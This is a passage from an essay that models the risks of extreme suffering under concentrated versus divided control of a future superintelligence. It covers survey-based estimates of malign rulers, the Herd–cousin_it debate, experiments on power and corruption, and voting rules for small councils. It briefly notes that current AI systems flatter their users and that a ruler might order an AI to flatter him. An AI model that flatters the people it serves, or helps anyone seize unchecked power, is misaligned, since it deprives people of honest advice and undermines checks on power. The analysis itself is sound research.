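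How much of their share such people would use for punishment depends on how many people they think must be punished. More than half of the participants thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. One percent of those alive today is 80 million people, a horrifying number, but an owner of a whole galaxy could imprison them all on one planet and use everything else as a paradise for the faithful. This would be an s-risk in its own right, and on a lexical view it would outweigh the paradise, but it would add far less to m than an owner who wanted as many victims as possible. It would be worse if the owner's doctrine required the number of the damned to keep pace with the number of the saved, or required new sinners to be created for punishment.

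Belief also affects s. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that most fanatics who gained power did so through coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. These fanatics were certain that they were right, despised compromise and would risk their lives for the cause. But fanatics also quarrel with possible allies, reject inconvenient facts and drive away talented people, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish physicists. These habits hurt them less in a sudden seizure of power than in a long competition between societies. By the essay's count, the only states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

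### Ranges for the malign share and the malign ruler

Nobody knows what fraction of the people who seem to want to hurt others would really devote a vast share of resources to it. All the estimates of m depend on this fraction, so the table applies two guesses for it, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, to the figures above.

| Starting group | Share of people | m if 1 in 100 would act | m if 1 in 10 would act |
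| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly agree they would like to make some people suffer | 6.4% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Ideological fanatics | 6–12% | 0.06–0.12% | 0.6–1.2% |
| Would create a system of endless punishment | 7–23% | 0.07–0.23% | 0.7–2.3% |

*Illustrative values of the malign share when every person holds an equal share.*

The groups overlap, so the rows should not be added together. A defensible range for m is about 0.05 to 3 percent. Values near the bottom seem more likely if most cruelty is personal and small in scale. Taking the punishment survey at face value would put m far above 3 percent.

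Unequal shares could move m either way. The fanatical states are poor, so dividing by wealth would give them less than dividing by headcount. But the samples of managers and professionals had nearly three times the general rate of psychopathy, which suggests that people with money and influence may be somewhat more malign than average.

The chance that a single ruler is malign depends as much on how the ruler is selected as on the share of malign people in the population. The next table extends the bell-curve calculation to three values of m.

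| Malign share of the population | Ruler picked by lottery | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.5% | 34% |
| 3% | 3% | 11% | 52% |

*Chance that the most successful seeker of power among eight billion people is malign, for different correlations between malice and success.*

For someone who seizes power, s could therefore be anywhere from about half a percent to about 50 percent. That range is nearly useless for deciding how much to fear a particular usurper, but it is more useful for comparing the two options, because most of the uncertainty about m carries over to s. Both are low if few people who say they want others to suffer would act on it at scale, and high if many would. In every row, even with the weaker correlation, the usurper is several times as likely to be malign as a person drawn at random. By the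 break-even condition, that is enough to rule out concentration for someone with a high exchange rate, unless division also leads to many threats being carried out.

A ruler chosen in some other way might be safer than one chosen by the lottery. Althaus and Baumann note that a hereditary monarch is about as likely to be malign as anyone else, and that a good selection procedure could do better. It would have to detect malice in people who are trying to hide it, and the record on this is poor. Harry Truman met Stalin and got the impression that he would stand by his agreements. When 91 organizational leaders and their subordinates rated the leaders for psychopathy, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.26. Althaus and Baumann would like tests that nobody can fake, perhaps based on how the brain responds to the sight of pain, but none exist yet.

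## Whether secure power makes its holder better or worse

The estimates of s describe a ruler's character on the day they take power. A single controller might then rule for thousands of years, and few people keep the same outlook for even thirty. If absolute power makes people kinder, a nasty usurper is less dangerous than the estimates suggest, but if it makes them crueler, a ruler who starts out decent is more dangerous.

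In 2026, Seth Herd, a writer on AI safety, and a blogger called cousin_it debated how risky it would be if one person, or a few, controlled a superintelligence that obeyed orders instead of acting on its own values. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising in response to the other. cousin_it expected terrible results. Herd was guardedly hopeful in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. Both would rather that nobody built such a machine, or that it followed good values of its own.

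### Herd's argument

Herd assumes that most people wish others more good than ill. He calls such people "basically good", a low standard that he thinks even most psychopaths meet. He attributes past rulers' cruelty mainly to competition, fear, greed and ignorance. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, and his advisers had strong reasons to lie to him.

Secure power with an honest AI adviser would remove these causes. Nobody could overthrow the ruler, and the AI could produce anything the ruler wanted and would answer questions truthfully. The last premise is that people's values improve over long reflection. Herd jokes that everyone might have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a decade or a millennium, but he doubts that a ruler's vanities and grudges would last forever.

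The argument works even if the ruler cares only slightly about other people. With a superintelligence, the ruler could make them all richer than kings with one instruction and give up almost nothing.

Herd gives a 90 to 99 percent chance of good to very good outcomes if one powerful person gains and keeps control. He puts the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control at 1 to 10 percent, and says he is very uncertain. He describes rule by one person as at most the best of several bad options, and he prefers it partly because he thinks widely shared AI would be unstable.

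These figures can serve as rough values for b and s. In the most hopeful case, where b is 99 percent and s is 1 percent, a single ruler is better than an empty universe for anyone whose exchange rate k is below 99. In the least hopeful case, where b is 90 percent and s is 10 percent, k has to be below 9. Someone with a high enough k could therefore accept all of Herd's estimates and still think the gamble not worth taking.

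The premise about goodwill is probably true, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because abundance makes cruelty as easy as generosity. Herd in effect subtracts a person's ill will from their goodwill, but a ruler with billions of galaxies could act on both, making nearly everyone happy while keeping a few galaxies for tormenting old enemies. If such a ruler used 99 percent of resources for good and 1 percent for torment, the future would be worse than an empty universe if k is above 99.

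### What past rulers did, and why

According to cousin_it, subjects have usually fared worse under more absolute and less accountable power. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. His power over each people can explain the difference, but his character cannot, since he was the same man in both places.

Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that someone with a superintelligence would not need anyone's rubber or labor. cousin_it had already pointed out that the early United States had little need of Native Americans' labor, and that this did not save them. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land, which someone who ruled other star systems would not need either. But cousin_it argues that even a ruler with territory to spare might rather fill it with newly designed creatures than with flawed human beings.

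The debate also covered Russian serfdom. Herd thinks the nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic. Freeing their serfs would have impoverished them, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced financial ruin. Herd admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models.

The landowners were motivated by profit, but TheCollector's *What Was Russian Serfdom?* says they also feared losing social control. After abolition in 1861, peasant death rates fell by 5.6 per thousand, and army recruits from provinces with the harshest form of serfdom grew 1.6 centimeters taller on average. Agriculture and industry also grew faster, so serfdom had been bad for Russia as a whole, though individual nobles may still have gained from it. If the nobles wanted control because they enjoyed being above other people, that is a problem for Herd, because abundance would not remove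 that desire. If they mainly feared revolt, secure power would remove the fear.

A similar objection is that people who are rich and safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control culture and opinion. Herd accepts that status would remain a motive, but he thinks the easiest way to be admired would be to give people what they want. A vain ruler could also order the AI to make everyone adore him. That future would be dismal, but it would not necessarily involve much suffering.

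The historical record best supports Herd's argument about ignorance. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years, and killed himself in disgrace. Herd estimates that famines caused by mismanagement under dictators killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though the figure depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted.

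cousin_it's main example of famine is British India, where famines killed many millions and then stopped with independence. Better information might have helped, but colonial officials also had little to fear from the people who were starving. Honest advice can tell a ruler that people are dying without making the ruler care.

One reader dismissed Herd's essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that hurting people for a small profit or pleasure is what makes someone evil, so showing that rulers had incentives does not excuse them. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive. The reader is right about the rulers' character, and Herd may be right about how they would behave once they had nothing to gain. But his reply covers profit better than pleasure, because someone who hurts people for fun can still enjoy it after becoming infinitely rich.

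### Experiments with small amounts of power

In ordinary life, it is hard to tell whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning power at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with 478 business students in Switzerland. They assigned 162 of the students to lead one or three anonymous followers each in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points, worth real money, and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 at a cost of 180.

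Leaders with one follower and no fourth option had a 39 percent chance of enriching themselves at the follower's expense. The chance was about 60 percent with either three followers or the fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

A second experiment tested whether leaders would stick to their own standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3 percent named the selfish option. Then 168 of them led for 15 rounds. Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 of the leaders two extra followers after the fifth round and the more lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 percent of those with low power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with high power. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them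 from the effect of power.

In one respect these leaders were safer than a king, because their followers did not know who they were and could not punish or replace them. Security alone did not make them generous. But money was still scarce for them, and the researchers changed the temptation along with the power. The fourth option tripled the leader's gain, and three followers split the loss, so each lost only a third as much. Selfish choices also always earned the leader more money, so the results are evidence about greed rather than cruelty.

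Other research suggests that power affects different people in opposite ways. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, meaning how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and were less alert to moral issues, while people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly and were more alert. *Out of Control!?* likewise describes recent evidence that power may amplify the dispositions people already have.

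The honesty result does not fit this pattern well. This may be because a questionnaire about honesty measures something different from moral identity, or because feeling powerful affects people differently from having real money to take. If amplification is the right account, power would make good rulers better and bad rulers worse.

Mead and colleagues (2018) studied whether narcissism explains how power corrupts. They told all 206 volunteers that they had the best leadership score, but made only half of them boss of a group task and gave the other half equal control over it. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* states the conclusion in its title. The researchers focused on entitlement, the sense of deserving more than other people, and on people with high testosterone, in whom Bendahan and colleagues had also found a stronger effect of power.

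*Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) comes closer to describing malice. It argues that people who feel powerful see less ambiguity about right and wrong, and so punish apparent wrongdoing more severely. In an office, that might mean firing someone instead of warning them, but a ruler with the same certainty could decide that traitors deserve to suffer for billions of years.

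Not every study finds that power does harm. *When those who know do share* found no clear evidence that power makes people withhold useful information, and only its first and smallest experiment showed any sign of it. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review, concludes that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its consequences are not always bad.

Nobody knows how well experiments that give someone an hour's power over a few students' earnings predict what a person would do with centuries of power over a universe. Herd thinks that secure, absolute power is "in many ways the inverse" of anything psychologists have studied. He has a point about greed, because a person who owns everything gains nothing by taking 60 points from a stranger. Findings that powerful people ignore advice and struggle to see other people's points of view are more likely to carry over, since neither problem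 depends on scarcity. But if the experiments are too unlike absolute power to count against Herd, they can't support him either.

### Whether the ruler would listen

Herd expects the ruler to hear critics call him "a tyrant, a child, and a buffoon", and to ask the AI whether they have a point. Today's AI systems flatter their users, but Herd thinks developers will have largely fixed this by the time AI is capable of taking over. A ruler who wanted flattery would then have to ask for it, and would remember doing so.

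cousin_it thinks rulers would never accept an AI that second-guessed them. They have always wanted yes-men, and cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic not restrict its use of the company's AI. A flattering AI would let a ruler drift into a private world in which other people mattered less and seemed less real.

In a note, Herd concedes much of this. He writes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead rulers to tell their AI explicitly to flatter them. They might need to give that order only once, because they would then hear little that could persuade them to withdraw it.

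Honest criticism might not work either. *Compliant sinners obstinate saints* reports experiments and field research in which power made people more likely to act on their own preferences and ignore social influence, whether that influence was ethical or unethical. This would make it harder for flatterers to corrupt a good ruler and for critics to reform a bad one.

Even an adviser that never lied would have to choose which truths to mention. It might correctly tell a ruler that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, or Christianity, or Scientology, and each suggestion could lead him to different conclusions. Herd expects most people to end up near a libertarian utilitarianism, valuing everyone's freedom and well-being while keeping many resources for their own projects, but a devout Christian might be just as confident that honest reflection leads to God.

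Another objection is that people behave well partly because others reward them for it. Friends, customers and voters punish selfishness, and over time this pressure shapes what people want as well as what they do. A ruler of everything would feel very little of it. Forethought also suggests that having power holders with different values plausibly improves moral reflection, which a lone ruler would miss out on.

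Some experimental evidence suggests that being watched matters. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse a desire for power or a documentary about China. Participants then divided money between themselves and a girl in need, either in front of the experimenter or in a sealed envelope. The film's effect on giving depended on whether the experimenter was present. The study tested wanting power rather than having it, so it is only a hint, but an absolute ruler would always be in the position of the participants who gave unobserved. Herd would answer that happy people almost never abuse those in their power, watched or not.

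Happiness might prevent moral growth. People often change their values because of hardship or an unwelcome argument, and a comfortable ruler could avoid both. A three-year-old with an AI that grants every wish could ask to become wise, but would probably ask for sweets. An adult has a better idea of what to ask for, but would still have many pleasant things to do instead of becoming wiser.

Herd replies that a ruler would have centuries to reconsider, and would have to never change his mind to keep a shallow vision of the future forever. But time helps only if rulers stay open to change. Suppose that in any century a ruler has a 10 percent chance of beginning serious moral reflection and a 10 percent chance of doing something that rules it out forever, such as altering his own brain to remove doubt. However long he lives, his chance of ever reflecting is at most about half. If he is three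 times as likely to close his mind as to open it, the chance is at most about a quarter.

Herd doubts that rulers would commit themselves early, because that would limit their freedom. But a fanatic may see doubt as temptation and want protection from it. A cautious ruler could also fix a spacecraft's instructions before launch, because a spacecraft that accepts new orders might accept forged ones. If the ruler had a change of heart three hundred years later, the spacecraft would still follow its original instructions when it arrived.

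### An average ruler and a sadistic one

Nearly all of Herd's argument is about people of ordinary character. It gives some reason to think that a selfish, frightened or ignorant ruler would improve, but much less reason to think that a sadist would.

Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that it makes a person's values more coherent. He concedes that this would be very bad if the values were bad on balance. He also accepts that some people really would prefer others to suffer, and that reflection could make that preference stable. Suppose a cruel ruler sometimes feels pity and lets a prisoner go. Reflection might make his values consistent by getting rid of the pity.

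Whether a malign ruler would improve depends on the kind of malice. A vengeful ruler may be the most likely to improve, because anger might fade once the enemy could never be a threat again. An honest adviser could correct a fanatic's factual mistakes, if the fanatic asked and believed the answer, but no fact refutes the belief that sinners deserve to be tormented. Sadists seem the least likely to improve, because safety and wealth would remove their fears but not their pleasure in cruelty, and an obedient superintelligence would help them inflict it.

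Power might also turn a decent person malign. Robespierre argued against the death penalty in 1791 and was a leader of the Terror two years later. Since he was also surrounded by war and conspiracy, Herd could reasonably blame fear. But it would take very few such cases to cancel the benefit of reforming sadists. Let r be the fraction of malign rulers who stop being malign under secure power, and let c be the chance that it turns any other ruler malign. Then:

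Eventual chance of a malign ruler = s·(1 − r) + (1 − s)·c

If s is 2 percent and secure power reforms half of all malign rulers, the chance of a malign ruler falls to 1 percent. But if it also corrupts one in a hundred of the others, the chance rises back to 1.98 percent. No experiment has measured r or c for anything like absolute power, so it seems best to leave the estimates of s unchanged, though Herd's argument is a reason to raise b somewhat.

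How much that matters depends on the exchange rate, k. If secure power made enough indifferent rulers benign to raise b from 50 to 90 percent, the value of concentration would rise by 0.4, whatever k is. If it instead made half of the malign rulers indifferent, reducing s from 2 to 1 percent, the value would rise by only 0.1 at k = 10 but by 1 at k = 100. The two improvements are equal at k = 40.

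Even if an indifferent future contains 1 percent as much suffering as a malign one, the rise in b is worth only 0.8 at k = 100, slightly less than halving s is worth. People with downside-focused ethics could therefore agree with Herd that power would improve most rulers and still reject concentrating it, because their decision depends mainly on the few rulers whom power would not improve.

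## How the number of power holders changes the odds

So far the ruler has been one person. Adding a second ruler, or a thousandth, makes it less likely that malign people hold all the power and more likely that at least one of them holds some. If each of N holders independently has a chance d of being malign, then:

Chance of at least one malign holder = 1 − (1 − d)^N

If one person in a million is malign, a group of 10,000 power holders has a 1 percent chance of including at least one malign person. A group of a million would include one on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63 percent, because some groups of that size would include two or three and others none. With eight billion holders, it is practically certain that at least one is malign.

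In this sense, dividing power among everyone guarantees that some of it goes to malign people. We don't need to know d to conclude this, because malign people would have to be rarer than about one in 11 billion before humanity had an even chance of including none. But the guarantee is only that there will be at least one, and we can't infer from it whether malign people would hold a millionth of the stars or a tenth.

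For smaller groups, the odds depend heavily on what share of people are malign. The earlier estimates of that share ran from 0.05 to 3 percent. At 0.05 percent, a group needs about 1,400 members to have an even chance of including someone malign, and about 9,200 to have a 99 percent chance. At 3 percent, it needs only 23 members for an even chance and about 150 for a 99 percent chance. A council of ten could easily have no malign members, but a large company almost certainly has some malign shareholders.

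Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to people who mean well. Suppose several people could each take an action alone, each judges separately whether it would do good, and it would in fact do harm. The action goes ahead if even one of them misjudges it. In one example, each person has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, so with four people the chance that someone acts is about 50 percent. In 1859, many Australian landowners could have released rabbits into the wild, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would be good for hunting. If one holder could ruin the whole future, d should therefore include people who would do it by mistake.

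### Forethought's estimate of the best number

Forethought's essay on moral diversity examines how many power holders would give the best chance of a very good future. In the auction described earlier, easygoers want only a good life nearby, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. The share used for good is B/(R + B), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals. If there are no bodhisattvas, the future is worth nothing, so at first each additional holder adds another chance of including one.

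To estimate how rare bodhisattvas are, Forethought multiplies three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 percent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good. Of those, 10 to 50 percent would reflect on their values in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of that group start from the right intuitions. The result is anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare, adding power holders keeps helping until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

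According to the essay, having more power holders also has other benefits, each of which stops growing at a different group size. If everyone values some shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects, a deal to fund it benefits them all only if at least a thousand people join. Forethought guesses that the actual fraction is between one and a millionth, so adding power holders helps until there are about a million.

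Improving moral reflection takes relatively few power holders. Most of the benefit of having equals who will argue comes from the first ten to a hundred. Adding holders, up to about 10,000, also raises the chance that someone will champion a rare moral view with an insight everyone else has missed. Beyond that, more holders add little, because at least one will probably have already told an AI to examine every known value system.

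Forethought estimates that the best number of power holders is about 10,000 to one million. It then adds destroyers to the auction, and even one makes the whole future worth zero. It makes a "wild guess" that their rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. With destroyers included, the best number of power holders is about 10,000.

An example with fixed rates shows why there is a best number at all. Suppose that one holder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, one in a million is a destroyer, and the rest are easygoers. The average value of the future is then:

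Value = ½ × (0.999999^N − 0.999799^N)

The first term in the brackets is the chance that nobody is a destroyer, and the second is the chance that everybody is an easygoer. The difference is the chance that somebody wants the distant galaxies and nobody ruins them. The formula multiplies this by ½ because bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, so each group gets half on average.

With 100 holders, the future is worth about 0.01, because there is a 98 percent chance that all of them are easygoers. With 10,000, it is worth 0.43. With a million, a bodhisattva is practically certain, but so many groups include a destroyer that the value falls to 0.18.

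### If a destroyer makes the future worse than empty

A value of zero is right for a destroyer who leaves the universe empty. A destroyer who took it over and filled it with torment would leave a future worth −k. Forethought does not consider this case, but the example can accommodate it by subtracting k times the chance that at least one holder is a destroyer:

Value = ½ × (0.999999^N − 0.999799^N) − k × (1 − 0.999999^N)

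Going from N holders to N + 1 changes this value by:

½ × 0.000201 × 0.999799^N − (½ + k) × 0.000001 × 0.999999^N

Roughly speaking, the positive part is the gain if the newcomer is the first person to want the distant galaxies, and the negative part is the loss if the newcomer is a destroyer. The gain shrinks as the group grows, because somebody probably wants the galaxies already. The loss stays almost the same for each newcomer. The best number of holders is where the two are equal:

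Best N ≈ 5,000 × ln(201 / (1 + 2k))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At k = 0, the best number of holders is 5,000 × ln(201), or about 26,500. At k = 10, the fraction is 201/21 and the best number is about 11,300. At k = 100, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm is zero and adding holders no longer helps.

| Number of holders | Chance of a destroyer | Value at k = 0 | Value at k = 10 | Value at k = 100 |
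| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | −0.0001 |
| 11,300 | 1.1% | 0.44 | 0.33 | −0.68 |
| 26,500 | 2.6% | 0.48 | 0.22 | −2.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.18 | −6.1 | −63 |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | 0 | −10 | −100 |

*Average value of the future if one destroyer is enough to ruin it, with holders drawn at random from the population.*

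The limit of 100 is the number of bodhisattvas for each destroyer. A newcomer is a hundred times as likely to be a bodhisattva as a destroyer, so adding one to a very small group is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the worst future is less than a hundred times as bad as the best is good. Other guesses about how common each type is would change the limit. If destroyers were as common as bodhisattvas, which is possible at the top of Forethought's range, nobody with k above 1 would want more than one holder. If one person in 100 million were a destroyer, the limit would be 10,000, and someone with k = 100 would want about 23,000 holders.

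At k = 10, choosing a sole ruler at random and dividing power among all humanity are both much worse than giving power to a group the size of a small town. However, the example makes an unusually pessimistic assumption about lone rulers, that nearly everyone is an easygoer who would leave the distant galaxies unused. Earlier examples gave a single ruler a 50 percent chance of being benign. If half of all people were bodhisattvas, the best number of power holders at k = 10 would be only about 16.

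### Whether one holder could ruin everything

These results depend on one person being able to spoil the future for everyone, which Forethought thinks is unlikely because the other holders would probably see the danger coming. If a lone destroyer had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the best number of power holders at k = 100 would rise from one to about 11,500, ignoring any harm that destroyers do within their own shares. That is nearly the same as the best number at k = 10 when success was certain.

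Even that may be too pessimistic for people who mainly fear torment. Forethought's examples of destruction are a wasteful race to grab space and the deliberate triggering of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Neither would fill the universe with victims. To produce a future worth −k, a malign holder would have to defeat all the others and then keep control of their territory, which is much harder than destroying everything. A sadist would also have no reason to trigger vacuum decay, because it would leave nobody to torment. Total ruin and total torment therefore need separate probability estimates, and the estimate for torment should probably be much lower.

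The results change if malign holders can harm only what they own. With equal shares and no trade, the average share owned by malign holders equals the malign rate however many holders there are, just as it does when a random ruler is compared with an equal split.

In the auction, sadists may do better than that. They could buy distant galaxies as cheaply as the bodhisattvas do, because the easygoers don't want them. If the destroyers in the example were sadists who each bid as much as a bodhisattva or a rival, they would get about one distant galaxy in 201, or half a percent, though they are only one person in a million. Eight billion holders would then be worth 0.45 at k = 10, not −10, and zero at k = 100. The limit is the same as before, but below it, adding holders no longer does more harm than good at any point. Sadists who wanted a few victims within reach rather than whole galaxies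 would buy far less.

### Holders who resemble each other

The formula for at least one malign holder assumes that each holder's character is independent of the others', and Forethought's estimates likewise assume that holders differ from each other as much as two people picked at random. These assumptions are least realistic for a close-knit group that seizes power together. Forethought thinks the problem is less serious when the holders are a broad class, such as everyone who owns capital.

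Suppose that one person in a hundred is malign. Ten strangers have a 9.6 percent chance of including at least one malign person, while ten people who all share the same character have a 1 percent chance. If one malign power holder could ruin everything, the similar group would be safer. It would be no safer if each member ruled only a tenth of the stars, because malign people would rule an average of 1 percent of the stars with either group.

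Similarity among power holders also reduces the chance of finding a bodhisattva. A thousand officials with ten distinct outlooks among them offer only ten chances of finding one. Counting each official separately would therefore exaggerate both the benefits and the dangers of such a group.

How the holders were selected matters more than how similar they are. The table treats a sole ruler as an ordinary person, but people who seize power are probably worse. If a usurper were ten times as likely as an ordinary person to be a destroyer and equally likely to be a bodhisattva, that ruler would be worth −0.0009 at k = 100. Any group of up to about 300 ordinary people would do better. The differences are tiny because few groups of this size include either a bodhisattva or a destroyer, but accounting for how a sole ruler gained power can still eliminate the preference for a single holder at k =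 100.

Forethought gives this kind of selection as one reason the best number of power holders may be higher than its models suggest. Another is that many ways of concentrating power are illegitimate. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important, more so than preventing a gradual concentration of wealth that still leaves many people with power. Someone with a high k has less reason than Forethought to favor larger groups, but at least as much reason to fear the people who carry out coups.

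### Small councils

Herd is cautiously hopeful about a single ruler but thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer. He suggests that if the group's AI were reliable enough that no member could gain from a power struggle, roughly averaging the members' desires would remove most of the risk from one horrible person.

Herd's suggestion can work only if the AI averages what the members want for each galaxy. Dividing the stars equally among five members is also a kind of average, but it gives a lone sadist a fifth of everything. Suppose all five rate a proposal to fill an empty galaxy with tormented minds, on a scale from −10 to +10. The sadist gives it +10. If the other four each give it −10, the average is −6 and the proposal fails. But if they only mildly dislike the idea because the galaxy is so far away, and each gives it −1, the average is +1.2 and the proposal goes ahead.

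Averaging therefore protects the victims only if the other members care enough about them. Here, the four must rate the proposal below −2.5 on average. Torture is terrible enough that they should, but many people today accept factory farming because they give little thought to the animals. The members may also have more galaxies than they can use, which would give them little selfish reason to object to what the sadist does with one.

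A majority vote would reject the torment in both cases. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, voting in effect uses the median opinion, so one extreme member cannot move the result far. If each of five members independently has a 5 percent chance of being malign, the chance that at least three are is about 0.12 percent, roughly one-fortieth of the risk with a single ruler.

The benefit is much smaller if the members are alike. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the five are a close-knit group with the same character. The risk of a malign majority rises to about 1.1 percent, and enlarging the council to seven barely reduces it, since nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that they are alike. The benefit also shrinks if malice is common among people who seize power. Five independent members with a 30 percent chance each of being malign would still have a malign majority 16 percent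 of the time. If each member's chance is above 50 percent, a council is more dangerous than a single ruler.

If most of the council is malign, rules that help it work together make matters worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. Each boss could destroy the cartel by pulling out, so the public is safer if they are all quick to do so. A lone decent member of a malign council could do some good by leaking its plans or refusing to cooperate, but would be powerless under strict majority rule.

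Deciding in a group may also make people more willing to harm others. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than ten thousand students, adolescents and other adults. Participants were more likely to pay to cause someone else a financial loss when they decided in a group than when they decided alone. VoxEU describes a version with 1,679 adolescents in Uganda and 630 in Slovakia, in which the groups were three people picked at random. Causing someone a financial loss is far less serious than torture, but the finding counts against assuming that a council will be as kind as its average member.

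A veto would protect against torment better than averaging or voting. If every use of a galaxy requires unanimous consent, a sadist can create victims only if everyone else agrees. If five members each had an independent 5 percent chance of being malign, all five would be malign about one time in three million.

The drawback is that anyone can also block something good. In the council of five, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one member is malign. Such a member could obstruct the rest out of spite, or demand a few victims in exchange for consent. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution that the others support.

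How much harm a veto does depends on what happens when the members cannot agree. If unclaimed galaxies stay empty, blocking a project means losing the good it would have done, and someone with a high k would accept that loss to prevent torment. But if vast numbers of beings are already suffering, a malign member could use the veto to keep anyone from helping them. A better rule might require unanimity to create minds but only a majority to relieve suffering, though the members would argue about which proposals count as relief.

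All these rules can fail if the council can change its own membership. Under majority rule, any three of the five members could expel the other two, and two of the remaining three could then expel the third. Each of the last two would have good reason to strike first. A council of five ordinary people could end as one ruler, probably the most ruthless of the five. Herd's condition that nobody can gain from a power struggle rules this out, but only if the AI refuses to carry out an expulsion even when most of the people it serves have voted for it.

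## Whether a malign minority can be held to its share

The case for dividing power, even among eight billion owners, assumes that sadists who start with a thousandth of the stars will never do more than a thousandth of the possible harm. That assumption fails if one owner can wreck what belongs to everybody, if owners can extort resources from each other by threatening to cause suffering, or if one owner conquers the rest, much as a council can shrink to a single ruler. But malign owners might do less harm than their share allows if people who hate suffering pay them to give up their plans.

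### Whether the most ruthless owner would win

Herd is much more worried about a world in which many people each command a powerful AI than about a single ruler. He argues that past balances of power lasted because rulers depended on the people they ruled and because nobody could invent new weapons quickly. An AI that can improve itself or design weapons removes both limits. He compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. While everyone's abilities keep changing, whoever uses a new weapon first may win outright. People who hesitate to strike lose, so the winner is likely to be vicious. Herd thinks the fear of retaliation might keep the peace for a while, but not forever.

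cousin_it replies that defenders will have new technology too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Larger weapons, such as nuclear bombs or redirected asteroids, are easier for a powerful government to detect. The ability to threaten the whole world is therefore a moving target, which small groups may never reach.

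This reply has to hold for every weapon anyone ever invents, and cousin_it admits that some weapon might be an exception. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* adds that attackers have a cost advantage. Releasing two engineered diseases at once is much cheaper than preparing for several, and someone whose missiles can't get past the interceptors can hide a bomb in a shipping container. The essay also argues that deterrence breaks down as more parties are armed, and concludes that a few governments should monopolize the most dangerous abilities before they become cheap.

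One reader of the essay came to the opposite conclusion. The reader expects cheap weapons to let a few people hurt the strongest power but not defeat it, and thinks this keeps ordinary people safe. Once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, the powerful had to take peasants into account. North Korea's government can use nuclear weapons to protect itself from other states, but its citizens have no similar protection from their government.

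A malign owner with cheap weapons could hurt the others, but would have to defeat them all to fill the universe with victims. Cheap weapons are therefore mainly a reason to fear destruction and extortion. Conquest requires a lead so large that the losers can't retaliate. Someone is most likely to have such a lead early on, when one AI project may be well ahead of the others and nearly everyone lives on one planet.

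Distance should make conquest harder later. An invading fleet has to carry its weapons and fuel between stars and slow down at the end, while the defenders can use the whole output of their own star. They could also surround their star with debris, since hitting even a small object at close to the speed of light would destroy a ship. But a projectile that never slows down would arrive soon after the light that warned of it, so defenders might keep out an invasion and still lose their planets. An aggressive owner could also delay fighting, send self-copying machines to unclaimed stars, and attack after outgrowing its neighbors.

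If defense has the advantage, it protects malign owners too. The same advantage that keeps the malign share m from growing would then keep e, the fraction of intended harm that malign owners manage to do, close to 1.

### How much a collapse would add

Let q be the chance that division collapses into rule by one winner, and let w be the chance that this winner is malign. Then:

Expected malign share = (1 − q)·m + q·w

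Suppose malign owners start with 1 percent of resources. If division has a 20 percent chance of collapsing and the winner would then have a 10 percent chance of being malign, the risk of collapse contributes 2 percentage points to the malign owners' expected share, twice what they started with. The 80 percent chance that division survives contributes another 0.8 points, for a total of 2.8 percent.

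| Chance of collapse | Winner malign 1% of the time | Winner malign 10% of the time | Winner malign 30% of the time |
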